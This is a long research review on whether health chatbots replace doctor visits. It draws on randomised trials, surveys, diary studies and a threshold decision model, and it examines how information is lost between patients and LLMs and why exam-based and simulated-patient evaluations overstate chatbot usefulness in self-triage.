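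No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used insurance claims, chatbot launches or chatbot outages to measure how many doctor visits chatbots replace. Economists have similarly used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT to study how people process financial information.

The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied 12,498 appointments that patients had booked online in June and early July 2025. Patients received a link to an LLM chatbot for a random half of these appointments, typically about a day before the visit. Attendance was almost identical, with 5,828 completed visits in the half with access and 5,838 in the half without, so the chatbot does not appear to have talked patients out of going.

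Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access to it, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. If one user in ten had stayed away, the no-show rate would have risen by about 1.7 percentage points from 6.6%. A trial of this size would probably have detected that, but it would probably have missed an effect of one user in fifty. More importantly, everyone in the analysis had already booked and paid, so it would not have included Dev, who made his decision before booking. This chatbot was also unlikely to keep people at home, because when it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time.

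Access to the chatbot may have prevented a few return visits. Patients who had it were 1.2 percentage points less likely to come back within two weeks, but the result was only marginally significant and did not hold in some stricter analyses. When Chen and colleagues followed the same patients from October to December, they found no significant difference in how many returned or how often. The chatbot had a clearer effect on the original visits. It did not change whether people came, but it raised the share of visits that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 percentage points, from a base of about 23%.

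### Telehealth and web search

Telehealth companies that connect patients directly with a doctor by phone or video raised the same question a decade earlier. Insurers and employers hoped to save money because a remote consultation costs less than a clinic visit. Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues tested this in *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending* (2017). They used three years of insurance claims from more than 300,000 patients to study care for acute respiratory illnesses. They estimated that 12% of the telehealth visits replaced a visit to another provider and 88% were additional visits. Annual spending on these illnesses rose by $45 per telehealth user.

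Video consultations don't save money overall when so few of them replace clinic visits. If a video consultation costs $50 and a clinic visit costs $150, a hundred video consultations cost $5,000. If they replace only 12 clinic visits, they save $1,800 in clinic costs. A third of them would have to replace clinic visits to break even.

*The current state of telehealth evidence* (2018), a review in *Health Affairs*, cites estimates that telehealth replaced in-person care anywhere from 12% to 85% of the time. A chatbot is probably a weaker substitute than a remote doctor, who can prescribe antibiotics or order an X-ray. Each question to a chatbot is also free or nearly free, so people will ask about things they would never have taken to a doctor. Both points suggest that a smaller share of chatbot conversations than of telehealth visits replace in-person care.

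More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. Even if only one in a hundred of them skipped a visit as a result, that would mean about three million fewer visits a week worldwide. An extra chatbot conversation costs an insurer nothing unless it leads to a visit or a test, so chatbots would not necessarily repeat the rise in spending that followed telehealth.

Web search is closer to chatbots in price and scale, but the evidence on it is weaker. Heumann and Steinhubl compared Google searches for three symptoms with national estimates of US outpatient visits, adjusted for population growth, from 2004 to 2019.

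| Symptom | Change in searches | Visits in 2004 | Visits in 2019 | Change in visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | +208% | 35 million | 20.4 million | −41.5% |
| Sore throat | +290% | 20.7 million | 12.4 million | −40% |
| Stomach pain | +490% | 24.8 million | 23.2 million | −6.3% (not significant) |

In the first two rows, searches appear to have replaced visits on a huge scale. That doesn't appear to be true of stomach pain, in the third row, where searches grew the most but visits hardly changed. People may be less willing to accept reassurance from a web page about stomach pain than about a cough, but the study can't test that.

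Heumann and Steinhubl also checked whether the number of searches helped to predict later visits, using a test known as Granger causality. It did for cough but not for stomach pain, and for sore throat the result depended on how they filled gaps in the visit data. A positive result shows only that searches help to forecast visits, and something else could be driving both. They suggest cost as a possible cause, citing a 2019 Gallup survey in which 33% of respondents said they or a family member had put off treatment in the past year because of it.

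The visit counts also have gaps. The national surveys have no figures for hospital outpatient clinics after 2011, seem to miss most urgent care visits and may not include telemedicine. In these data, someone who went to an urgent care clinic instead of a family doctor for a sore throat in 2019 could therefore look the same as someone who searched Google and stayed at home.

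## The severity threshold: when people still want an examination

Most people have a severity threshold, the point at which they stop relying on rest, a search engine or a chatbot and go to have the problem examined. For the 17 people whom Xiao and colleagues interviewed, it was a condition that felt serious and needed medical equipment to examine. The researchers conclude that these people used LLMs only for minor discomfort and everyday health questions, but that doesn't quite follow, because someone who intends to go to hospital with anything serious can still ask ChatGPT first. At least two of the participants saw doctors after asking an LLM.

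### Feeling serious and needing an examination

The interviewees' threshold depends on both how serious a condition feels and whether a doctor needs equipment to examine it. Many complaints meet only one of these criteria. An ear that has felt blocked for a week seems like a mere nuisance, but wax, fluid behind the eardrum and a hole in the eardrum can all feel much the same. A doctor needs an otoscope, a small lighted instrument for looking into the ear, to tell them apart. High blood pressure is a more extreme case because it usually causes no symptoms and detecting it takes a cuff.

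A woman who has had the same kind of migraine since she was nineteen may be vomiting in a dark room and feel far worse than someone with a blocked ear. Yet a doctor would learn most of what matters from her description of the attack, and the examination would probably be normal.

Taken literally, the interviewees' rule would keep both of these people at home. The interviewees probably didn't mean it so strictly, but the difference matters for what a chatbot can do. Whether a blocked ear needs an otoscope is textbook knowledge and hardly varies between patients, but how serious a condition is depends on the person's age, medical history and appearance. A chatbot has this information only if the person types it or it is in their records.

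Other studies suggest that the need for an examination and the seriousness of the problem each matter to people separately. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), interviewees considered whether they would recommend ChatGPT to a doctor who was unsure of a diagnosis. Many objected that an accurate diagnosis needs a physical examination, and one preferred "a doctor who can observe and interact with me". In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), actors who played patients trusted text chat with a minor problem such as a sinus infection, but wanted a human by video or phone for anything serious or urgent, and one gave raised blood pressure as an example. A doctor on a video call can't measure blood pressure any better than a chatbot can, so the actor wanted a human voice and a sense of security. People who feel seriously ill seem to want a person, whether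 or not that person can examine them.

Some people use a different threshold. In *AI as a Medical Ally*, Raina, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 46 people in India, most aged 18 to 24, when they consult a doctor. Half said they went after looking the problem up and trying home remedies, while ten waited until it seemed serious, seven waited until it got worse, and five went immediately. Trying a home remedy first is sensible for a sore throat, but it takes days, which is too long for some conditions.

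### Asking the chatbot where the line is

People who plan to see a doctor about anything serious must first judge what is serious, and many ask a chatbot. Survey results on this are similar, though the questions are worded differently. Some of the shares below are rough estimates from the published figures.

| Survey | What people reported | Share of health users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
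| King's College London (UK) | Unsure whether the concern was serious enough for a GP (among their top three reasons) | 39% | 16% |
| KFF (US) | Wanted to look up information before deciding whether to see a provider (a major reason) | 41% | 13% |
| KFF (US) | Used AI in the past year for help deciding whether to see a doctor or seek care | 55% of those who asked about physical health | 16% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues (US) | Ever use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor | 44% | 15% |

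So roughly one adult in seven, in both countries, has used a chatbot to help with this decision. The true number is probably higher, because someone who asks only what is causing their symptoms, and learns that it is probably a cold, has in effect also received advice on whether to see a doctor. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 50% of all chatbot users use chatbots to figure out what is causing their symptoms, while 29% ask for help deciding whether to go to a doctor.

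People trust chatbots with minor complaints, but they also use chatbots to find out whether a complaint is minor. If a reply makes a serious condition seem minor, their rule of seeing a doctor about anything serious doesn't protect them, because they don't think it applies. They can still sincerely tell researchers that they rely on chatbots only for minor problems.

The same difficulty applies to the 21% of users in the King's College London survey who decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot said. Some of their complaints will have been too minor to need a doctor and others may not have been, but, as King's College London notes, "without clinical oversight, there is no way to know which." The survey also asked when people would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care that no professional reviews. The most common answer, chosen by 27%, was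 "for minor or non-urgent conditions only", which requires someone or something to decide beforehand which conditions qualify.

In *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors’ Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools*, every participant preferred to get advice about their cancer from a clinician, but they generally saw no need to ask one about a minor issue, such as a minor side effect of a procedure. Patients can easily mistake a serious symptom for a minor one. During chemotherapy, a temperature of 38°C can be an emergency because the drugs weaken the immune system, but the patient may feel only slightly unwell, dismiss the fever as a minor side effect and ask a chatbot instead of a clinician.

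Users' hopes can make the problem worse. Xiao and colleagues warn that some patients who believe they are healthy keep denying the disease in their prompts until ChatGPT gives them the answer they want.

The circle is not always harmful. Without a chatbot, people still decide whether a complaint is serious by guessing, asking a relative or searching the web. If a chatbot's assessment of urgency is more accurate than theirs, it will improve the decision even though they can't check it. A nurse on a telephone line is in a better position, because callers can answer the nurse's questions without knowing what is serious.

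People seem more willing to use AI for this judgement at home than to accept it in a hospital. When King's College London asked whom they would trust more to decide the order in which emergency patients are treated, 65% chose a doctor and 10% an AI system. Half still preferred the doctor when the question described one at the end of a long, busy shift. At home, however, people rarely have a doctor with them when they consult a chatbot.

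### Four weeks of diaries

Surveys can't show how a person's sense of the threshold changes during an illness. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients in China for four weeks. Their conditions ranged from sinusitis and a broken leg to thyroid cancer. Each day the patients recorded what they had asked LLMs, what clinicians had told them and what they had decided, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

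A 21-year-old woman with an inflamed ear consulted two Chinese chatbots, Doubao and DeepSeek. Both stressed that the problem was serious and recommended an immediate examination with an otoscope. "After hearing that, I immediately decided to go to the hospital," she wrote. The chatbots had made her complaint pass both of the tests that Xiao and colleagues' interviewees described, because it now felt serious and she knew it needed an instrument. She had a perforated eardrum and made 13 clinic visits in the four weeks, so the advice seems to have been sound. But she also complained that a warning about her cranial nerves had made the condition "sound so serious", and on the tenth day, when she wanted advice on caring for it at home, she kept being told to see a doctor.

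Another patient, who had an ovarian cyst, used a chatbot to set her own threshold. According to the chatbot, normal bodily changes may last only a day or two, whereas signs of disease last more than three days and come with abdominal pain. She judged her own changes to be normal. The rule is easy to apply, but it would miss any disease that causes no abdominal pain. Cao and colleagues don't report whether a doctor agreed with her.

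The same patient often felt dizzy, and she was reassured when a chatbot suggested low blood pressure and fully explained the causes, the remedies and when to seek care. Another woman, who was dizzy while recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb), got a long list of possible causes, including anaemia, and couldn't tell whether any applied to her. Her doctor attributed the dizziness to weakness after the operation and a drop in blood pressure on standing, and advised her to sit for three minutes before getting up. She got a diagnosis of her own case, whereas the first patient had only a plausible explanation, which anyone with a blood pressure cuff could have checked.

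Chatbots also helped some patients decide to get an examination for reasons unrelated to severity. A 21-year-old with a gynaecological problem feared that doctors would assume she had been reckless, but she felt encouraged after talking to Doubao and went for a check-up.

Patients gradually left "small matters" to the chatbots. All but one asked about diet, and 14 asked which hospital or department to choose. Of the 587 diary entries that recorded a consultation, 478 (81%) involved only LLMs, 80 involved both LLMs and clinicians, and 29 involved only clinicians. These proportions are weak evidence of how patients ordinarily seek advice, because the researchers paid $1.50 for each entry that described a consultation and nothing for a day without one. A patient with nothing to report therefore had a small incentive to open a chatbot.

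Most of the 25 were also female and well educated, and their average age was 25. To qualify, they had to be managing an active health concern and expecting several clinic visits in the coming month. Most had therefore already crossed the threshold, so the diaries are better evidence about decisions between visits than about the first decision to go. Even so, three of them made no visits during the study, including a 21-year-old woman with chest pain and palpitations. It isn't clear whether a chatbot contributed to this, but Cao and colleagues worry about what they call "misplaced calm", in which a gentle and thorough explanation comforts someone who needs urgent care.

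### Experiments with mild and severe illness

A good test of the threshold would randomly present people with a mild or a severe complaint and see whether they chose a chatbot or a doctor. The closest to this is a pair of studies in *Do Mildly Ill Patients Really Need an Offline Doctor?* (Chen and Lu, 2026). In the first, a field experiment with 676 mildly ill people, the researchers examined how intelligent an AI diagnostic system seemed, how well it explained itself and how far it took account of the individual. All three affected how much people trusted the system, and people who trusted it more wanted in-person care less. Trust in the system's competence had a stronger effect than trust based on warm feelings towards it. Among people who were more afraid of medical care, trust in its competence mattered less and trust based on warm feelings mattered more.

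The 205 critically ill people in the second study also came to trust a well-designed system, but their trust did not significantly reduce their reliance on in-person care. This fits with interviews in which people say they are happy to use AI instead of a doctor for a mild illness but not for a serious one.

The evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. The second study had less than a third as many people, which made its margin of error nearly twice as wide, so it could easily have missed an effect that the first would have detected. Severity was also not randomly assigned, and critically ill patients differ from mildly ill ones in many other ways. The critically ill patients also already knew how ill they were. The people at risk from the circle are those who don't know how ill they are, and neither study looks at them separately.

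In four online experiments, Chen, Wang and Qiu (2026, *Who is more trustworthy?*) showed people screenshots of triage by either a human or an AI doctor. Participants trusted the human more, and experience with AI narrowed the gap without closing it. For less sensitive tasks, they felt about as close to a very human-like AI as to a human doctor, but for more sensitive ones they felt closer to the human. A sensitive problem can be harmless, as a rash in an embarrassing place usually is, so these experiments can't show where people's severity threshold lies.

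### A rule for when to go

Doctors face a similar problem when they have to decide whether to treat a disease that a patient may not have. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two cut-off points for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing first above the "test-treatment" threshold. A test is worth doing only between the two, where its result could change the decision.

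*How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a sore throat. If a streptococcal infection is likely enough, the benefits of an antibiotic outweigh its harms, and at some probability of infection the doctor has no reason to prefer either choice. Other researchers have extended this threshold from treatment to referral. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* proposes a broader "decision threshold" that covers sending a patient to a higher level of care, and *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* uses the threshold model to explain how health professionals decide whom to refer. A patient deciding whether to see a doctor is making much the same decision about themselves.

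For a patient, the rule can be very simple. Let p be the probability of a serious disease, B the benefit of catching it at this visit, and C the full price of the visit, including time and embarrassment. The visit is worthwhile if p × B is greater than C, or in other words:

go if p > C / B

Suppose a visit costs $200 and catching the disease is worth $20,000. The threshold is then 200 ÷ 20,000, or 1%. Someone with a 2% chance of having the disease should go, because the visit is worth $400 to them on average, more than the $200 it costs.

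Now suppose 1,000 people in this position first ask a chatbot that detects 80% of serious cases and correctly clears 80% of harmless ones. It wrongly reassures four of the 20 who have the disease and correctly reassures 784 of the 980 who don't. Four of the 788 people it reassures are therefore seriously ill, or about 0.5%. That risk is below the 1% threshold, so staying at home is justified for all 788, although it will turn out badly for the four who are ill.

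If the chatbot detects only 50% of serious cases, it reassures ten of the twenty people who have one. That is about 1.3% of the 794 people it reassures, which is still above the threshold. People in this situation should see a doctor whether the reply is reassuring or alarming, so they gain nothing by asking.

As with the medical tests Pauker and Kassirer analysed, asking a chatbot helps only when the person's chance of serious disease falls in the range where the reply can change the right decision. That range is about 0.25% to 3.9% with the better chatbot and 0.4% to 1.6% with the worse one. Someone below the range should stay at home whatever the reply, and someone above it should see a doctor.

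The threshold depends on the price of the visit. The next table uses the same assumptions as before: the better chatbot, a $20,000 benefit and a 2% starting chance. A reassuring reply lowers that chance to 0.5%, and an alarming one raises it to about 7.5%.

| Full price of the visit | Threshold | Without asking | After a reassuring reply | After an alarming reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.25% | Go | Go | Go |
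| $200 | 1% | Go | Stay at home | Go |
| $500 | 2.5% | Stay at home | Stay at home | Go |
| $2,000 | 10% | Stay at home | Stay at home | Stay at home |

When a visit costs $200, the chatbot prevents visits that people would otherwise make. At $500, it leads people who would otherwise stay at home to see a doctor. At $50, people should go even after a reassuring reply, so a chatbot may be good enough for someone with an expensive doctor but not for someone with a cheap one. At $2,000, the advice is to stay at home even after an alarming reply. Most doctors will think this is wrong, and for many emergencies it would be, since catching a heart attack in time is worth far more than $20,000.

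Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out in *The threshold model revisited* that the original model did not explicitly take the decision-maker's values and preferences into account. In the patient's version, these affect both B and C, so two people with the same cough and the same chance of pneumonia can reasonably choose differently. The rule also leaves out the diagnoses doctors miss, which lower the benefit of going, and the option of waiting. If a condition develops slowly, catching it on Thursday may be worth almost as much as catching it on Monday, so B, the benefit of going today, is small and waiting makes sense. If it develops within hours, B is nearly the whole value of the treatment.

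The biggest practical problem is estimating p, because hardly anyone with a cough knows whether their chance of pneumonia is 2% or 0.5%. People go by how ill they feel instead.

### Why felt severity misleads

How bad a symptom feels depends heavily on where it is. A paper cut hurts because fingertips are full of nerves, but lung tissue has few nerves that sense pain, so a tumour can grow there for a long time without hurting. The body also compensates for illness, so a healthy young adult who is bleeding internally can maintain nearly normal blood pressure for a while before it drops quickly.

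Some dangerous conditions begin mildly, or even seem to go away. In a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain. One arm may go weak for ten minutes and then recover completely. The risk of a full stroke is highest in the next few days, when the person may think the problem is over. A single, painless episode of blood in the urine can be the first sign of bladder cancer. The early hours of meningitis can feel like flu.

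Other symptoms are frightening but usually harmless. A burst blood vessel on the surface of the eye can turn the white bright red overnight, but if there is no pain, injury or change in vision, it normally clears up within a couple of weeks without treatment. Loose crystals in the inner ear can make the room seem to spin violently whenever someone turns over in bed. The spinning can cause a fall, but it isn't a sign of a stroke.

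Doctors rely less on a symptom's intensity than on red flags, which are symptoms or details that point to a dangerous cause and call for prompt care. With a headache, they ask how fast it came on. A headache that reaches its worst within a minute may mean bleeding around the brain, even if it has eased by the time the patient describes it. A familiar migraine that has built up over an afternoon may hurt more but be much less dangerous.

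Some serious conditions feel mild, which also weakens the case for staying at home in the earlier example. The chatbot's 80% detection rate there was an average across all serious cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two-thirds of those cases feel serious and the chatbot detects 95% of them, but only 50% of the third that feel mild. The average is still 80%. But people with crushing chest pain tend to call an ambulance, so those who ask a chatbot whether they need a doctor are more likely to feel only slightly ill. If all of them feel that way, the chatbot detects only 50% of the serious cases among them, and a reassuring reply leaves their chance of serious disease at about 1.3%, still high enough to justify the visit.

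## What is lost between the person and the chatbot

A chatbot can recognise a serious illness only from what the person types, and its reply helps only if the person takes it in. The calculations above left out both steps. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured what is lost at each step in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

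### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best level of care for each. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. In one scenario, the participant plays a 20-year-old man who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. The researchers also included the fact that he is studying electrical engineering, because they wanted participants to work out for themselves which facts mattered.

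Participants chose a level of care from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E (the emergency department) or an ambulance. They also named every medical condition they considered relevant to the choice. Four other doctors had separately listed the plausible conditions for each scenario, and an answer counted as correct if it included any of them, even if it also included wrong ones.

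The researchers assigned people at random to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, each running on a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. Command R+ searches the web before it replies. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Most participants completed two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses between August and October 2024.

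The researchers also gave each model the full text of every scenario and asked it the same two questions, to see how it did without a person in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Participant named a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Over 40% |
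| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Participant chose the right disposition | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | No significant difference |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People who used the same models named relevant conditions far less often, and less often than the control group, who mostly used Google. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that more than 40% of the control group named a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a rate of about 47% if a third of chatbot users succeeded. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

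In self-triage, deciding how urgently to seek care matters more than naming the illness, and using a chatbot made no detectable difference to that decision. Across all four groups, 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. Given the whole scenario, the models alone scored 13 percentage points higher than the participants. A trial of this size could have missed a difference of about five points between groups, but probably not one of 13.

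All four groups underestimated urgency on average. The choice of scenarios may explain part of this, since people can only underestimate a case that needs an ambulance and only overestimate one that needs nothing. Chatbot companies have a reason to make their chatbots cautious, but Bean and colleagues found no significant sign that the chatbots led people to choose more urgent care.

GPT-4o hadn't helped the people who used it, but they had no way of knowing that, and they were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

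### Details that never reach the chatbot

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message contained only part of the information the model needed. Seven of these people mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, but the other nine never did.

One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the reply suggested indigestion. The participant had not mentioned where the pain was or how often it came. Gallstone pain is typically in the upper right of the belly and returns in attacks, so these details would have helped distinguish it from indigestion.

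*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (The Star, 2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes the missing details as "user error" in about half of cases. That seems harsh. Doctors ask about symptoms because they don't expect patients to know which ones matter. Andrew Bean told the newspaper that the burden should not necessarily fall on users, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

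Some participants made the task harder. Several mainly asked closed questions. When they asked whether the problem could be related to stress, for example, they got answers about stress. One deliberately held back information and used it later to test the conditions the chatbot suggested. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that people tend to give information gradually instead of all at once.

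The models also made mistakes with the information they had. In two of the 30 conversations, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In two more, the model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the person gave further details. In another, it gave a British participant part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Users could sometimes correct the model's mistakes. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, the participant redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion.

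Together, these problems reduced how often a relevant condition came up by about 26 percentage points, from 95% of the models' answers when they had the full scenario to an average of 69% of conversations.

### Two headaches

In the best-known example from the trial, two people given the haemorrhage scenario both used GPT-4o. The first wrote of "a terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down and light that hurt their eyes. GPT-4o replied that this might be a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark, quiet room, fluids and painkillers from a pharmacy. The second wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", with a stiff neck and trouble concentrating, and that they could not stand the light. They asked what to do. GPT-4o named meningitis and a brain haemorrhage and told them to go to the emergency room or call emergency services.

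Bean and colleagues present the pair as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to very similar messages. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told The Star. Mahdi said nobody knows why the replies differed so much.

But only the second message says that the headache came on suddenly, which is a red flag, so a doctor who read both would also find the second more alarming. The doctor would not have told the first person to lie down, though, because a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis. The first person left out the most important detail in the scenario, and the model gave its advice without asking how quickly the pain began. That question would have brought out the missing detail.

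One pair also can't show which difference mattered. The second person called the headache the worst ever and asked directly what action to take, and either could have changed the reply. LLMs can also give different answers to the same message. To separate these explanations, someone would have to send each version many times, changing one phrase at a time.

### Answers that people leave behind

A relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants named one in their final answer. So at most half of the useful suggestions reached the final answer, and the true share is probably a little lower, because some participants will have thought of the condition themselves.

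The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes the replies as a mixture of good and poor recommendations that users struggled to tell apart. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, two seemed to treat the chatbot like a person, and one of them remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

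The scoring exaggerates this loss somewhat. It didn't penalize wrong guesses, so anyone who copied out every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about twice as well. Models answering alone may have benefited from this, because a longer list is more likely to contain a match. But in real life, a list that includes both tension headache and meningitis doesn't help a person decide whether to go to hospital. The disposition scores don't have this problem, since everyone had to choose exactly one disposition.

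A small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests why people choose badly. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and how well they conveyed urgency, but the laypeople rated all three favourably and hardly distinguished between them. The physicians judged ChatGPT's answers more accurate and complete, while the laypeople found them harder to understand. The experiment included only ten laypeople, aged about 25 on average, so this is a hint at most, but it fits the Oxford result.

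People who can't sort through the possible diagnoses sometimes give up and go to a doctor. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 24 people in Germany to think aloud while they consulted either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker, about a written case. One participant was sure the problem was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Another, who used Ada, said there were so many possibilities that "before I go crazy, I would see a doctor as soon as possible". People who were confident in their own judgement from the start often saw no need to ask.

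### Why exams and simulated patients gave no warning

Before 2026, most evidence that chatbots were good at medicine came from exam questions. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, drawn from MedQA, a widely used collection based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark. These exam scores were higher than the scenario scores of people using the models in every comparison on naming conditions and in 26 of 30 on dispositions. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

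An exam question tests a model on a case that somebody has already worked up. The writer has found out where the pain is and how it started, put it into medical language and usually supplied a short list of answers. Neither of the losses in the trial can occur, because no patient has to supply the details or use the answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing stage the "preformulation gap" and points out that doctors traditionally close it by taking a history.

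Having a second LLM play the patient is cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues also tried this, using GPT-4o. They gave it a scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge and instructed it to describe the symptoms briefly in everyday language. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time.

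The simulation therefore reproduced part of the fall in accuracy at naming conditions but none of the fall in accuracy at choosing a disposition, where the models alone had averaged 56.3%. It also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only two or three points higher for dispositions, compared with the ten points that perfect prediction would give. For conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated.

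One reason may be that ten copies of the same model behave much like one person asked ten times. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or none did. A simulated patient also has every detail of the scenario in its instructions, and it doesn't get bored or misread the reply.

Researchers have found similar problems outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks and found that simulated users create an "easy mode" by cooperating too readily, writing in much the same style and showing little real frustration or ambiguity. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated how well AI systems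 did on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones, so developers can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount. Simulated users were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of African American and Indian English. If the same holds for health chatbots, simulated testing could miss failures that mainly affect some groups of patients.

Mahdi wants developers to test these systems on diverse, real users before release, much as drug companies have to run clinical trials. Such tests cost more than scoring a model on an exam, but the cost isn't prohibitive. The Oxford participants received £2.25 each, or less than £3,000 in total.

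### How well people judge urgency without help

Whether a chatbot is good enough depends partly on how well its users would manage alone. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of self-triage. Across these studies, unaided laypeople chose the right level of care in 47% to 62% of cases, LLMs in 58% to 76%, and symptom checkers in 11.5% to 90%.

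| What the case needed | Laypeople | LLMs | Symptom checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 67.9% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Urgent care | 50.0% | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| Non-emergency care | 70.8% | 94.1% | 69.7% |
| Self-care | 35.6% | 10.8% | 42.1% |

By these averages, laypeople miss about a third of emergencies and seek professional care for roughly two-thirds of the problems they could treat at home. The LLMs in the review were no better at recognising emergencies. They nearly always recommended seeing a doctor, which is correct for every case that needs non-emergency medical care and wrong for every case that needs only self-care. They therefore did very well on the first group and very badly on the second.

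The averages come from only a few studies, especially for LLMs, and none tested a model newer than GPT-4. Seventeen of the 19 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one area, most often because they used tidy, invented cases. The layperson scores can't be compared directly with the 43% in Bean and colleagues' Oxford trial. Most of the studies used three or four levels of care, while the trial used five and accepted only an exact match, so someone who chose A&E when urgent primary care was best was marked wrong.

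None of the studies in the review tested people and a tool together. Kopka, Wang and colleagues did so in the second part of their project, a randomised trial with 600 people in Germany in March 2024. Each participant read one of 27 cases written by real people who were deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada and chose again.

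Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, while ChatGPT's left it almost unchanged, at 54.8% before and 54.2% after. Most of Ada's benefit came from minor problems. The share of self-care cases that people judged correctly rose from 13% to 37% with Ada but fell from 16% to 8% with ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have helped with emergencies, where accuracy rose from 68% to 91%, but those percentages correspond to 15 and 20 people out of 22, a sample too small for the increase to be statistically significant.

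Researchers, not the participants, entered the cases into ChatGPT and Ada. ChatGPT received the full text, so no details were left out. Kopka and colleagues therefore removed the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial, but ChatGPT still didn't improve people's decisions overall. Most participants (83%) kept their original choice after reading its advice, and those who changed it mostly moved towards more urgent care. This caution helped little with this set of cases, many of which were not urgent. Ada's result shows that people can make good use of advice on a screen, at least when somebody else has answered the app's questions correctly.

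### How far the results reach

The Oxford participants were acting out scenarios. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI in medicine at Stanford University, told The Star that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. It is hard to say whether they would do better. A person in pain knows where it hurts and has more reason to answer carefully than a participant paid £2.25. But the scenarios described the important symptoms for the participants, and a frightened person at home might not notice that their headache had started unusually fast.

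The control group may also have been unusually hard to beat. Participants' comments suggested that people who searched the web often ended up on the NHS website, which is free, written for patients and clear about when to get help. A chatbot might compare better in a country where the first search result is a forum or an advertisement. Because the control group could use any source, the trial doesn't show how chatbots compare with having no help.

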